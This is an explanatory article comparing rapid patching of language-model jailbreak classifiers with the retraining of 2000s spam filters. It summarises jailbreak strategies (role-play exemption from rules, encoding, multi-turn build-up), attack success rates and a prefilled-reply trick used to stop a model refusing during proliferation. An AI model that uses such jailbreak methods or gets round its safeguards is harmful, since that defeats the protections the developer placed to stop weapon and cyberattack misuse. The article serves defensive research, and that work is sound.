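# Rapid patching of language model safeguards compared with the retraining of spam filters

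## Jailbreaks, input classifiers and defence by reaction

Developers train large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, including requests for help making a chemical weapon. They also add further safeguards around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. No developer has found a way to rule out jailbreaks, and since 2024 some have proposed a defence much like the spam filtering of the 2000s, in which the developer accepts that some attacks will get through, detects them, and quickly updates the filter. Whether this is a sound plan depends largely on what an attacker can do before the update arrives.

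### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A spam filter and a safeguard classifier do the same basic job. Each scores how likely a stranger's text is to be unwanted, and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The stranger can then rewrite the text and try again.

Many spam filters of the 2000s scored a message by its words. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes filters that learn a weight for each word from mail that people have already sorted into spam and good mail. Suppose "free" counts +2, "money" +2 and "meeting" −1, and the filter blocks anything above 3. A message with "free" and "money" scores 4 and goes to the junk folder. The spammer can lower the score to 2 by splitting "free" so that the filter no longer recognises it, or by adding "meeting" twice, and the recipient still sees an advertisement. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio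 and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, traces the first such demonstrations to 2004, when researchers tricked spam filters with a few changes that left the message readable.

A safeguard classifier uses a language model where the spam filter used a list of weights. The most relevant kind here is the input classifier, a separate model that reads a request and can block it before the main model answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one by placing the user's whole request in a template that describes the classification task and training a language model to predict the verdict as the next piece of text. They paired it with an output classifier, which scores the answer as the main model writes it and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

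Splitting a word in two is unlikely to fool a classifier of this sort. More elaborate rewriting can, but it makes the model less competent, much as disguising spam makes it harder to read. The size of the loss varies a good deal between jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions on a hard science test correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that disguise both the request and the answer.

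No threshold separates wanted from unwanted text perfectly. A miss is an unwanted text that gets through, and a false positive is a harmless message or request that the filter blocks. The table gives invented counts for a day with 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Block if the score is above | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, let through |
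|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 9,895 |
| 0.6 | 85 | 15 | 60 | 9,840 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 600 | 9,300 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 catches 37 more harmful requests and blocks 595 more harmless ones, about 16 for each extra catch. This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request does more than 16 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. At 0.9 nearly every blocked request is harmful, while at 0.3 six out of seven are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

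Email providers set the threshold for removing a message high, since losing a job offer harms the recipient more than receiving a stray advertisement. Goodman and colleagues report that filters removed a message only when the algorithm rated it as almost certainly spam. Some filters had two thresholds. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes one of these, SpamBayes, which sorted mail into spam, legitimate and unsure.

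Developers of language models also have to limit false positives, and they may fix that rate first and then measure how many attacks the classifier catches. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds in their early tests so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. Developers who worry more about missed attacks accept more false positives. In a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic explains that it gave the classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, knowingly blocking more harmless requests to let fewer dangerous ones through.

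Moving a threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the developer has to change the scores themselves, which usually means retraining the classifier on new examples.

### Universal jailbreaks and the attack success rate

Many jailbreaks get one harmful answer out of a model and then fail on the next question. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a domain and draws out detailed, specific information. They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a person without training who wants to make a weapon needs correct help at many separate steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so one lucky answer is of little use. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the testing that he and his colleagues do at the UK AI Security Institute, compares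 a universal jailbreak to a recipe that an attacker can reuse.

Testers define a universal jailbreak in different ways. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's public contest in February 2025 required detailed answers to all eight of its questions. Two reports of "no universal jailbreak found" may therefore be based on different tests.

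The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary of the research, reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

That is a large improvement, but it does not show that a persistent attacker will fail. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in fifty attempts with probability 1 − 0.956⁵⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are not independent. Fifty versions of a bad idea may all fail, and a developer can ban an account that keeps triggering the classifier. But an attacker also learns from failures, which a test with a fixed set of prompts does not capture.

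### Reaction as a loop

A reactive defence changes in response to attacks it has observed. It runs as a loop of four steps.

1. **Observe.** The defender finds out that an attack got through, from a complaint, a researcher's report or a review of past conversations.
2. **Label.** A person or a program marks the example as an attack, so that it can serve as training data.
3. **Generalise.** The defender trains the classifier to catch other texts built in the same way, because the attacker need not send exactly the same text again.
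4. **Redeploy.** The updated classifier replaces the old one for all users, preferably after a check that it does not block many more harmless texts.

The attacker then looks for another way past the safeguards, and the defender repeats the process. The exposure window is the time from the first use of a working attack until a patch blocks it. During that window, the attack works for anyone who knows it.

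Email providers retrained their spam filters with the help of users who labelled their own mail. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer way to generalise from one observed jailbreak, called proliferation, in which a language model writes many variants of it as training data.

The cycle of attack and retraining is much older than language models. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes it as an arms race, with spam as one of its examples. The adversary studies the classifier and builds an attack, then the designer analyses the new samples and retrains the classifier or adds features that can detect the trick. The paper contrasts this with proactive defence, in which the designer prepares for attacks that nobody has yet seen by simulating the most likely ones before release and building countermeasures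 where they seem necessary.

They claim that this delays the adversary, not that it ends the race. Each new way through takes the adversary more time, skill and resources, and the system stays secure for longer with less human supervision.

A purely reactive defence cannot prevent an attack that no one has seen before, as Biggio and Roli point out, so it does not protect the first victim of a new trick. However, in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) showed in a game-theoretic model that a reactive defender can compete with the best fixed proactive defence, provided the defender learns from past attacks in general and does not overreact to the latest one.

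The same classifier can be both a proactive and a reactive defence. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The defence is proactive because these examples are generated before any attack occurs. When a new attack appears, the developer can amend the list and retrain the classifier, which makes the defence partly reactive.

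### Why developers turned to reaction

In November 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response, which means updating a safeguard soon after a few examples of a new jailbreak appear. They argued that no static defence had proved invulnerable, and that attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest within hours of release. They feared a repeat of computer vision, where researchers had written thousands of papers over a decade on making image classifiers robust to manipulated pictures and had made what one leading researcher in the field called "limited progress". If developers could not build a model that withstands persistent attack, the paper suggested, they might at least monitor for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly.

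Anthropic's contest of February 2025 was a fair test of a static defence, because the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in one way, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also noted that in live service it could have watched for users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and then patched the vulnerability.

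Static defences have since become considerably stronger. Davies's team broke one model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed over seven hours to break another released six months later. The team had still jailbroken every model it had tried. Cunningham and colleagues report that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on their newest system produced no universal jailbreak, but they write that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

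FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test. It estimates that any universal jailbreak the same method might find for those two would cost more than $14,000. The test covered only the attacks that FAR.AI ran, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

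The case for reaction has therefore shifted somewhat since 2024, when a static defence might be broken on its first day. Breaking the best static defences now takes hours of expert work or thousands of dollars, which will deter casual attackers and probably make successful attacks rarer. Developers still have to react to the remaining attackers, who are likely to be more capable and determined.

### The argument from spam

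Peng and colleagues took their warning from computer vision, where static defence had done badly. Spam offers a more hopeful precedent. Goodman and colleagues had suggested as much from the other direction: they thought that methods from spam filtering might apply wherever an active opponent tries to defeat each new defence. Neither work sets out the whole argument. Assembled from the two, it has these premises:

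- Reaction kept spam tolerable.
- Jailbreaks resemble spam in the respects that made reaction work.

If both are true, there is good reason to expect that reaction will keep jailbreaks tolerable as well.

The claim about spam has decent support. Goodman and colleagues reported that spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in the mid-2000s, but that only a small fraction of it reached users. They judged it "an annoyance that has stabilized at a tolerable level", and thought that inboxes would be overwhelmed without constant innovation in the filters. Providers also blocked the addresses that spam came from and checked whether mail really came from the domain it named, so retraining explains only part of the result.

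The claim that the two cases resemble each other is harder to judge. Both involve scores, thresholds and attackers who rewrite their text. These features explain why there is an arms race, but reaction could still fail in such a race. Reaction seems to have worked for spam because providers saw the attacks in bulk and had labels they could mostly trust, retraining caught up with new tricks often enough, and a message that slipped through usually wasted only a few seconds of its reader's time.

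Peng and colleagues write that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single malicious output can directly cause substantial harm. They expect it to work better where each failure does little harm. They also ask whether the attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model or only a few.

The comparison with spam filtering may hold for some kinds of misuse but not others. Missing one jailbreak that produces scam emails does about as much harm as missing one spam message. A single miss could do far more harm in catastrophic misuse, where someone uses a model to cause large-scale harm, such as with a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. Even then, if the project needs weeks of the model's help, the developer has some time to notice the misuse and patch the safeguards.

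## How spam filters were retrained in the 2000s

In the 2000s, email providers usually responded to new spam by collecting fresh examples and retraining their filters on them. It is hard to say how much of their success against spam came from retraining and how much came from their other defences.

### From a reported message to a new filter

Each round of retraining began when the current filter sorted incoming mail. The provider needed people to point out the filter's mistakes. Gmail gave its users "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message from their own mail as spam or good.

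Providers also got labels from spam traps, which are decoy addresses that a company advertises where spammers will find them. Nobody has an honest reason to write to these addresses, so the company can treat whatever arrives as spam. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, mentions that filtering companies such as BrightMail used them to get a continuous supply of clean spam examples.

Traps supply no legitimate mail, so providers still depended on users for examples of it. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reports that many people seldom or never pressed the buttons, and that many rarely checked the spam folder for good mail. Those who did press a button were correcting a mistake, so the provider had to guess which other messages the filter had sorted correctly. Suppose a new campaign gets 1,000 messages into inboxes and users report 300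 of them. If the provider adds the other 700 to the training data as good mail, retraining makes the campaign look more legitimate to the filter. Google chose its training messages with rules of thumb meant to limit this problem. Spammers could also corrupt the training data on purpose.

A shortage of labels hindered spam filters less than misleading labels did. Sculley and Wachman (2007, *Relaxed Online SVMs*) used a public evaluation of spam filters to test one that requested labels mainly for messages it was unsure about. With labels for only a small fraction of messages, it performed nearly as well as a filter that had a label for every message.

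Once it had new labels, the provider could retrain the filter on recent mail, dropping the oldest messages as new ones arrived, or adjust the existing statistics after each message and then discard the message. Spam filters usually worked in the second way, according to *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009), where "ham" means legitimate mail. Computing time was a fairly minor problem, since by 2007 engineers could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour. However, Taylor and colleagues point out that in a concentrated campaign, such as a fraud against the customers of one bank, the source and content of the messages could also change every hour.

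### A worked update

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a naive Bayes filter, which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe as the de facto standard for spam at the time. For each word, the filter compares the share of spam messages that contain it with the share of legitimate messages that do. The ratio of these shares, r, is the evidence that the word provides. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence and simply multiplies the ratios:

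odds of spam = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

The prior odds are the number of spam messages for each legitimate one, before the filter looks at any words.

Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and a spammer starts writing "v1agra". No message in the data contains this spelling, so its share is zero in both classes and the ratio of the shares, r, is undefined. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding two imaginary messages to each class, one with the word and one without. Both shares become (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2), or about 0.1%, and r is 1. The misspelling therefore has no effect on the message's classification, while the correct spelling would have counted heavily against it.

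Users then report 20 spam messages that contain "v1agra". There are now 1,020 spam messages in the data, and the shares are:

- in spam, (20 + 1) / (1,020 + 2) = 21/1,022, or about 2.05%
- in legitimate mail, (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) = 1/1,002, or about 0.10%

The misspelling is now about 20.6 times more likely to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. If a message would otherwise have a 50% probability of being spam, this word raises it to about 95%. The table lists the ratio for other numbers of reports.

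| Reported spams with the misspelling | Share of spam (smoothed) | Share of legitimate mail (smoothed) | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.60% | 0.10% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 2.05% | 0.10% | 20.6 |
| 100 | 9.17% | 0.10% | 91.8 |

A few reports therefore have a large effect, but a cautious filter needs more than one suspicious word to class a message as spam. Fawcett mentions an early filter that required a probability above 0.999, or odds above 999 to 1. After 20 reports, the rest of the message would still have to provide odds of nearly 50 to 1 that it was spam.

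The spammer can easily respond in two ways. One is to use a new misspelling, such as "vi4gra", whose ratio starts at 1. The other is to add a word that is common in legitimate messages. If "meeting" appears in 100 of the 1,000 legitimate messages and 4 of the 1,020 spams, its ratio is about 1/20.6, so adding it once cancels the effect of all 20 reports.

### What changes in real mail

Researchers in the early 2000s often tested spam filters on a fixed collection of messages. Fawcett argued that this left out much of what makes filtering hard on a live account, where the mail keeps changing.

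The proportion of spam changes over time. Fawcett combined one site's spam for 2002 (an average of 146 messages a week) with legitimate mail he had saved himself (about 12 a week), and found that the weekly share of spam ranged from 67% to 99%. In another person's mail over a single month, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%. The samples are small, and the first mixes two people's mail, but they are enough to show that a filter can't assume a fixed proportion. When the share of spam rises from 32% to 90%, the prior odds in the formula above rise about 19-fold, nearly as much as the 20 reports changed the evidence from "v1agra".

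Blocking good mail does more harm than missing spam, but nobody knew how much more. Among the guesses Fawcett lists, one programmer counted the words in his legitimate mail twice, and a group of researchers tried treating a blocked legitimate message as 1, 10 and 100 times as bad as a missed spam. Fawcett calculated that if a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, missed spam makes up only about 4% of the potential harm from errors when 32% of mail is spam, but 47% when 90% is spam. The best filter may therefore change from week to week as the proportion of spam changes.

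The content of spam also changes, and some of these changes would have happened without any filter, because topics go in and out of fashion. Fawcett tested the words in the 2002 spam for sudden bursts and found that "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" all surged in the same week, during a wave of bank-transfer scams. "Christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003 spammers sent large numbers of advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's "most wanted", and the campaign soon died down.

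Other changes in spam were attempts to beat the filter, such as splitting words with invisible formatting codes. Some filters then stripped out the codes and counted them as further evidence of spam. Fawcett expected this race to continue and suggested that filter makers might respond by releasing new versions faster.

### How fast an old filter failed

Spam changed so much that a filter nobody updated should have got worse. Two studies tested this and differ on how soon it happened.

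Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested a spam filter on two people's mail. The first mailbox held 160,000 messages from about eight months, 95% of them spam, and the second held about 207,000 from eleven months. They trained the filter on a single month's mail, taken from further and further back, and always tested it on the most recent month. The filter used logistic regression on four-character strings from the start of each message, including the headers (the technical lines that record a message's sender and route). Their main measure of error was the chance that a randomly chosen spam message gets a lower spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

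Old training data did surprisingly little harm. In the first mailbox, the error was 0.02% with training mail from the latest month, 0.2% with mail about six months old, and 0.1% with mail about seven months old. In the second, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025%, a difference well within the study's margin of uncertainty.

Updating only the spam or only the legitimate mail could be worse than updating neither. When the researchers combined new spam with old legitimate mail, the filter blocked a great deal of legitimate mail because it was using dates and server names to separate new messages from old ones. Removing these clues solved the problem in the first mailbox, but in the second the filter still made more errors on whichever kind of mail the researchers had left old. This matters for a provider that gets plenty of fresh spam from traps but little fresh legitimate mail.

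The results come from two mailboxes and one type of classifier, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack warn that naive Bayes may behave differently. They conclude only that a filter can sometimes remain acceptable without recent training data. Filtering was probably harder for large providers, since spammers could open accounts with them and send test messages until one got through. Hotmail's engineers deployed techniques that had worked well on old mail and found that spammers adapted within a week.

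In a second study, which covers a much longer period, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, on 2.2 million spam messages that traps had collected between 1998 and 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*). SpamAssassin contains hundreds of rules, each of which looks for one trick, such as a disguised spelling of "Viagra". It adds up the scores of the rules that match and usually marks a message as spam if the total reaches 5. Developers rewrote the rules every year or two, so the study tests a slower reaction than daily retraining.

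Each release's new rules matched most often in spam from around the time it came out, and less often afterwards. The 2009 release was the only exception, probably because it was too new for spammers to have responded. The researchers also sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases caught them. The table gives the percentage of each group that each release caught, and its last row weights the groups by size.

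| Group of spam (share of archive) | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam (41%) | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Caught reliably from 2007 (36%) | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Caught reliably only in 2009 (12%) | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Hard for every release (11%) | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
| Whole archive | 30 | 39 | 35 | 44 | 80 | 87 |

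The 2002 rules would have caught about 30% of the archive, and the 2009 rules about 87%. The comparison overstates how well the later releases worked, because their developers had already seen most of the spam in the test. The archive also contains no legitimate mail, so the study does not measure how much of it the newer rules blocked. However, the developers' hindsight does not explain why the old rules failed. By 2010, nearly half of all spam belonged to the group that the 2002 to 2004 releases missed almost entirely.

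Some tricks nearly disappeared once a rule could detect them. The share of spam with an invalid message identifier that imitated Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% to 1%, and the share with subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Others persisted, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5% of spam after SpamAssassin began checking for them. Calais Guerra and colleagues also noticed that developers mostly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least a tenth of the total, so a rare trick could go years without a rule against it.

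The two studies are compatible. A filter that uses thousands of small features, including those in the headers, may last for months, while a list of specific tricks goes out of date over several years. Updating mattered in the long run, but there is weaker evidence that filters needed it every day, except perhaps at the large providers that spammers studied most closely.

### The objection that spam is not just drift

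Machine learning researchers call a gradual change in the data "concept drift", and they have built learners that follow it by giving more weight to recent examples. Dalvi and colleagues objected that such learners do not solve the spam problem, because they account for changes over time but not for changes made in response to the classifier. Christmas advertisements arrive in December whatever the filter does, whereas a spammer adds "meeting" to a message because the filter associates that word with legitimate email. A learner that follows drift will eventually adjust to this trick, but it cannot predict the next one.

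An alternative was to treat filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's designer. The spammer looks for the cheapest change that gets a message past a naive Bayes filter, and makes it if it costs less than the message is worth. The designer can do the same calculation. To judge a message, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that a spammer would have turned into it. Innocent-looking text can therefore count as suspicious if it is what a well-disguised spam would look like.

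The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In one scenario, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message.

| Filter | Spams missed, of 481 | Legitimate messages blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes, spam with added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the added words | 93 | 0 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter, and adjusting the filter to anticipate those words restored its performance. The result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

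The spammer and the filter also played repeatedly, which is closer to the retraining loop. In each round, the spammer adapted to the previous round's filter. The filter that anticipated the spammer did better in every round than a naive Bayes filter trained on the previous round's results. The game never stabilized, because words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so spammers dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, they looked legitimate again, and spammers went back to using them.

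Calais Guerra and colleagues found that the share of spam that best matched the 2007 filter rules rose again in 2010. They suggest that spammers had returned to tricks that the newest release detected poorly. They propose combining old and new filters, since a filter that follows only the latest spam can let older kinds back in.

The objection is sound, but the damage was smaller in practice than in the game, where the spammer alters every message in the best possible way. Many real spammers did not bother or did not know how. About a fifth of the spam in 2010 was still of the "classical" kind, which even the oldest rules caught more than half the time. Retraining could therefore remove a lot of mail from other spammers even if it lagged behind the most skilled ones.

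Keeping up also took a lot of work. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that the only remedy in 2004 was "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier", which took considerable human effort. They hoped to automate part of this, but thought complete automation would never be possible. SpamAssassin's developers, for example, published 25 versions between 2002 and 2010. Compared with the 2005 release, the 2007 release had 367 new rules and left out 231 old ones.

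### Defences that did not depend on the wording

Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, tested eleven versions of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages one person received over eight months. The filters processed the messages in order and received corrections as they went. Filters that used the content of the messages could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

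That supports the claim that retraining was enough for a mailbox like this one. Providers, however, had several other defences.

Sender reputation was one of Gmail's most important defences. Google kept a running count of the spam and good mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain (the part of an email address after the @). Mail from a source with a very low reputation went straight to spam, according to Taylor and colleagues. A spammer who rewrote the text kept the same bad reputation unless he also changed the source. The counts came partly from the "Report Spam" button and partly from Google's own classifiers, so reputation was also a reactive defence and relied on many of the same labels.

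Email authentication made it harder for spammers to exploit another domain's reputation. Two systems, Sender Policy Framework and DomainKeys Identified Mail, let the receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it names. They stop spammers from sending mail under the domain of a bank or a shop, but they do not detect spam, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it. Spammers responded by opening thousands of accounts at reputable free email services, whose mail passed the checks. They had people, some of them paid, solve the puzzles meant to stop automatic sign-ups.

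Blocklists are shared lists of addresses from which a server refuses mail. They are simple and cheap, but they block an address only after someone has noticed it sending spam. Providers updated most lists hourly, so some spammers bought enough capacity to send tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour before moving to another. In the terms used for jailbreaks, the exposure window was about an hour.

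The most drastic measure was to cut spammers off the internet. On 11 November 2008 two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers controlled six major botnets (networks of hijacked computers that sent spam). Hines (2009), in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*, estimated that spam fell worldwide by 50 to 75%. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) reports that spam fell at least slightly in 87% of the regions that sent it, but that the total volume had returned to its earlier level.

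The McColo case also provides the most direct evidence of how much spam each type of defence handled. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider first applied checks that needed little computation, such as blocklists and the rejection of mail to addresses that did not exist, and passed the remaining mail to a content filter. Before McColo was disconnected, the initial checks stopped between 32% and 56% of the spam, depending on the day. Afterwards they stopped about 43%, with less variation from day to day. The content filter therefore handled roughly half of the spam.

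Some of the checks that took little computation blocked much less mail after the shutdown. Rejecting mail to non-existent addresses had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days, but afterwards it stopped only about 50,000 a day. Blocklist rejections also fell by more than total spam did, although Clayton had usable data on this for only half a month and a few customers. The takedown seems to have removed much spam that was already easy to block, so people whose provider relied on blocklists would have noticed less improvement than the headlines suggested.

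These shares do not measure how much each defence contributed. The content filter might also have caught a message that a blocklist stopped first, and Taylor and colleagues say that many of Google's defences overlapped. If the provider had run the content filter first, the filter's share would have been larger. The share also does not show how much of the filter's success came from retraining, since a filter left without updates for six months would still have caught some spam.

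A single filter can use both the wording of a message and its source. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack removed the headers from the first mailbox, the error rose from 0.02% to 0.6% with recent training data, and it reached 1.7% with older training data. The filter evidently drew much of its accuracy from how a message had travelled. Without that information, it was less accurate and went out of date faster. The researchers suggest that spammers changed their text often but kept sending it through much the same botnets.

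Separating the contributions would require running the same mail through the full set of defences, then repeating the test with each one removed in turn, including retraining. None of these studies did that, and it would be difficult to do now. Calais Guerra and colleagues had to switch off SpamAssassin's blocklist checks because copies of the old lists were not always available. Such a test also would not account for the fact that spammers would have written different messages if blocklists had not existed.

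Email providers responded to who sent spam as well as to how it was worded, and spammers often found the wording easier to change. The claim that providers kept spam tolerable by reacting to it is therefore better supported than the narrower claim that they did so by retraining filters on text. An AI developer who retrains an input classifier but does nothing about the accounts behind the attacks would be copying only part of what worked for email.

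## How an input classifier is patched from a few jailbreak examples

Email providers retrained their filters on a steady supply of labelled spam. A developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example of it, which is very little for training a classifier that must also catch variants. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed proliferation, which means generating more examples from the few available. Later systems have automated more of the work, and one of them has updated a commercial product since April 2026.

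### From one jailbreak to a thousand

Peng and colleagues consider a developer who has already found a jailbreak that worked. They assume the developer can recognise a harmful answer, for instance through slow human review, but only after the user has received it.

The developer first generates many variants of the observed jailbreak, a step called proliferation. A language model (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the tests) receives the jailbreak together with a different harmful request. It summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that applies this strategy to the new request. Because the model has safety training and might refuse, the researchers wrote the first words of its reply. They generated 1,000 attempts for each jailbreaking strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests. If a classifier saw a strategy used only for questions about picking locks, it might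 learn to block questions about locks instead of the strategy.

Next, the developer adds an equal number of harmless requests, so that the classifier cannot do well on the training data by blocking everything. Peng and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to ChatGPT.

The developer then fine-tunes the classifier on the mixture. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a small amount of new data. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They trained the classifier for one pass over 10,000 to 12,000 examples, depending on the model it protected.

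The last step is to reset the threshold. Fine-tuning also changes the scores of harmless requests, so the old threshold may no longer give the same rate of false positives. Suppose the classifier used to block 20 of 1,000 harmless requests and now blocks 50. The developer raises the threshold until the classifier blocks 20 again. If it still stops more attacks than it did before fine-tuning, it has become better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests, not just stricter.

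Many of the proliferated prompts were failures. In one case the target was bomb-making instructions, but the model wrote a request for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. The training data contained roughly 1,000 attack examples for each strategy, as many as there were attempts. So the researchers apparently kept such failures and labelled them as attacks, but the method still worked well.

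### Five ways to use the examples

Fine-tuning the classifier is only one use for proliferated jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues compared five.

- Guard fine-tuning is the method described above. "Guard" is their word for the input classifier.
- Text-matching rules look for particular patterns of characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a rule for each jailbreak and each proliferated variant, and had up to five tries to produce one that matched the attack and no harmless request in a test set. The system blocks a prompt if any rule matches it.
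- The embedding method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a simple statistical classifier on these lists.
- Guard few-shot leaves the classifier's weights alone. It finds the five known attacks that most resemble the new prompt and shows them to the classifier as examples. *GuardrailAgent*, a system from 2026, also relies on stored jailbreaks, and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) suggests refreshing the collection weekly or monthly.
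- The defence prompt is a short text added to the end of the user's message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these texts to remind the main model of its principles, and revised them until the jailbreak failed and a harmless request still got an answer.

Fine-tuning the classifier requires a training run for each patch but doesn't increase the compute needed per request. The few-shot method requires no training, but the classifier has to process five extra examples with every request.

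### What the 2024 benchmark found

The researchers tested the five methods on RapidResponseBench, a benchmark built around six jailbreaking strategies. One strategy used a second language model to rewrite a request until it succeeded. The others hid the request inside a harmless-looking task, told the model to change its rules, filled the prompt with examples of compliance, led up to the request over several messages, or encoded it.

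Each strategy also had an out-of-distribution variant, a modified form that was not among the training examples. Some variants used a different code or cover task, while others added more examples or combined the original trick with another. The researchers ran every strategy on 100 harmful requests to obtain training examples, on another 100 to test the known forms, and on a further 100 to test the variants. They protected three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct) with the same input classifier, Llama-Guard-2-8B.

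With one observed example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on known forms and by 93.6% on altered ones, averaged over the three models. If both kinds had succeeded half the time before the patch, known forms would succeed 0.2% of the time after it and altered forms 3.2%, which is 16 times as often.

Proliferation lowered the average attack success rate across known and altered forms from 12% to about 1.3% with 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy. In the run without proliferation, the classifier trained on the one observed jailbreak, repeated until the data set was equally large, so the improvement came from varied examples rather than more training. Using a stronger proliferation model helped less. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the rate by about 40%, and some steps up brought no improvement.

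Proliferation helped the other methods less. It roughly halved the attack success rate for text-matching rules and embeddings. Without proliferation, the defence prompt did better than guard fine-tuning, but adding proliferation hardly improved it.

On known forms, text-matching rules were nearly as quick to learn as guard fine-tuning, and a single example per strategy reduced attack success more than 15-fold. They did considerably worse on altered forms. Peng and colleagues do not explain this, but it may be because of how Claude wrote the rules. Each rule had to match one particular attack and no harmless request, and the easiest way to do both is to pick out a distinctive phrase. Suppose a jailbreak tells the model to answer as "a sea captain with no rules". Proliferation changes the harmful request and keeps the structure, so most variants will still mention the sea captain, and a rule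 that matches "sea captain" will block them. The rule will miss the attack if the attacker changes the captain to a pilot or encodes the whole text.

A language model can learn broader features, such as an instruction to play someone exempt from the rules. This can't be the full explanation, because the embedding method also did much worse on altered forms, even though it does not depend on exact phrases.

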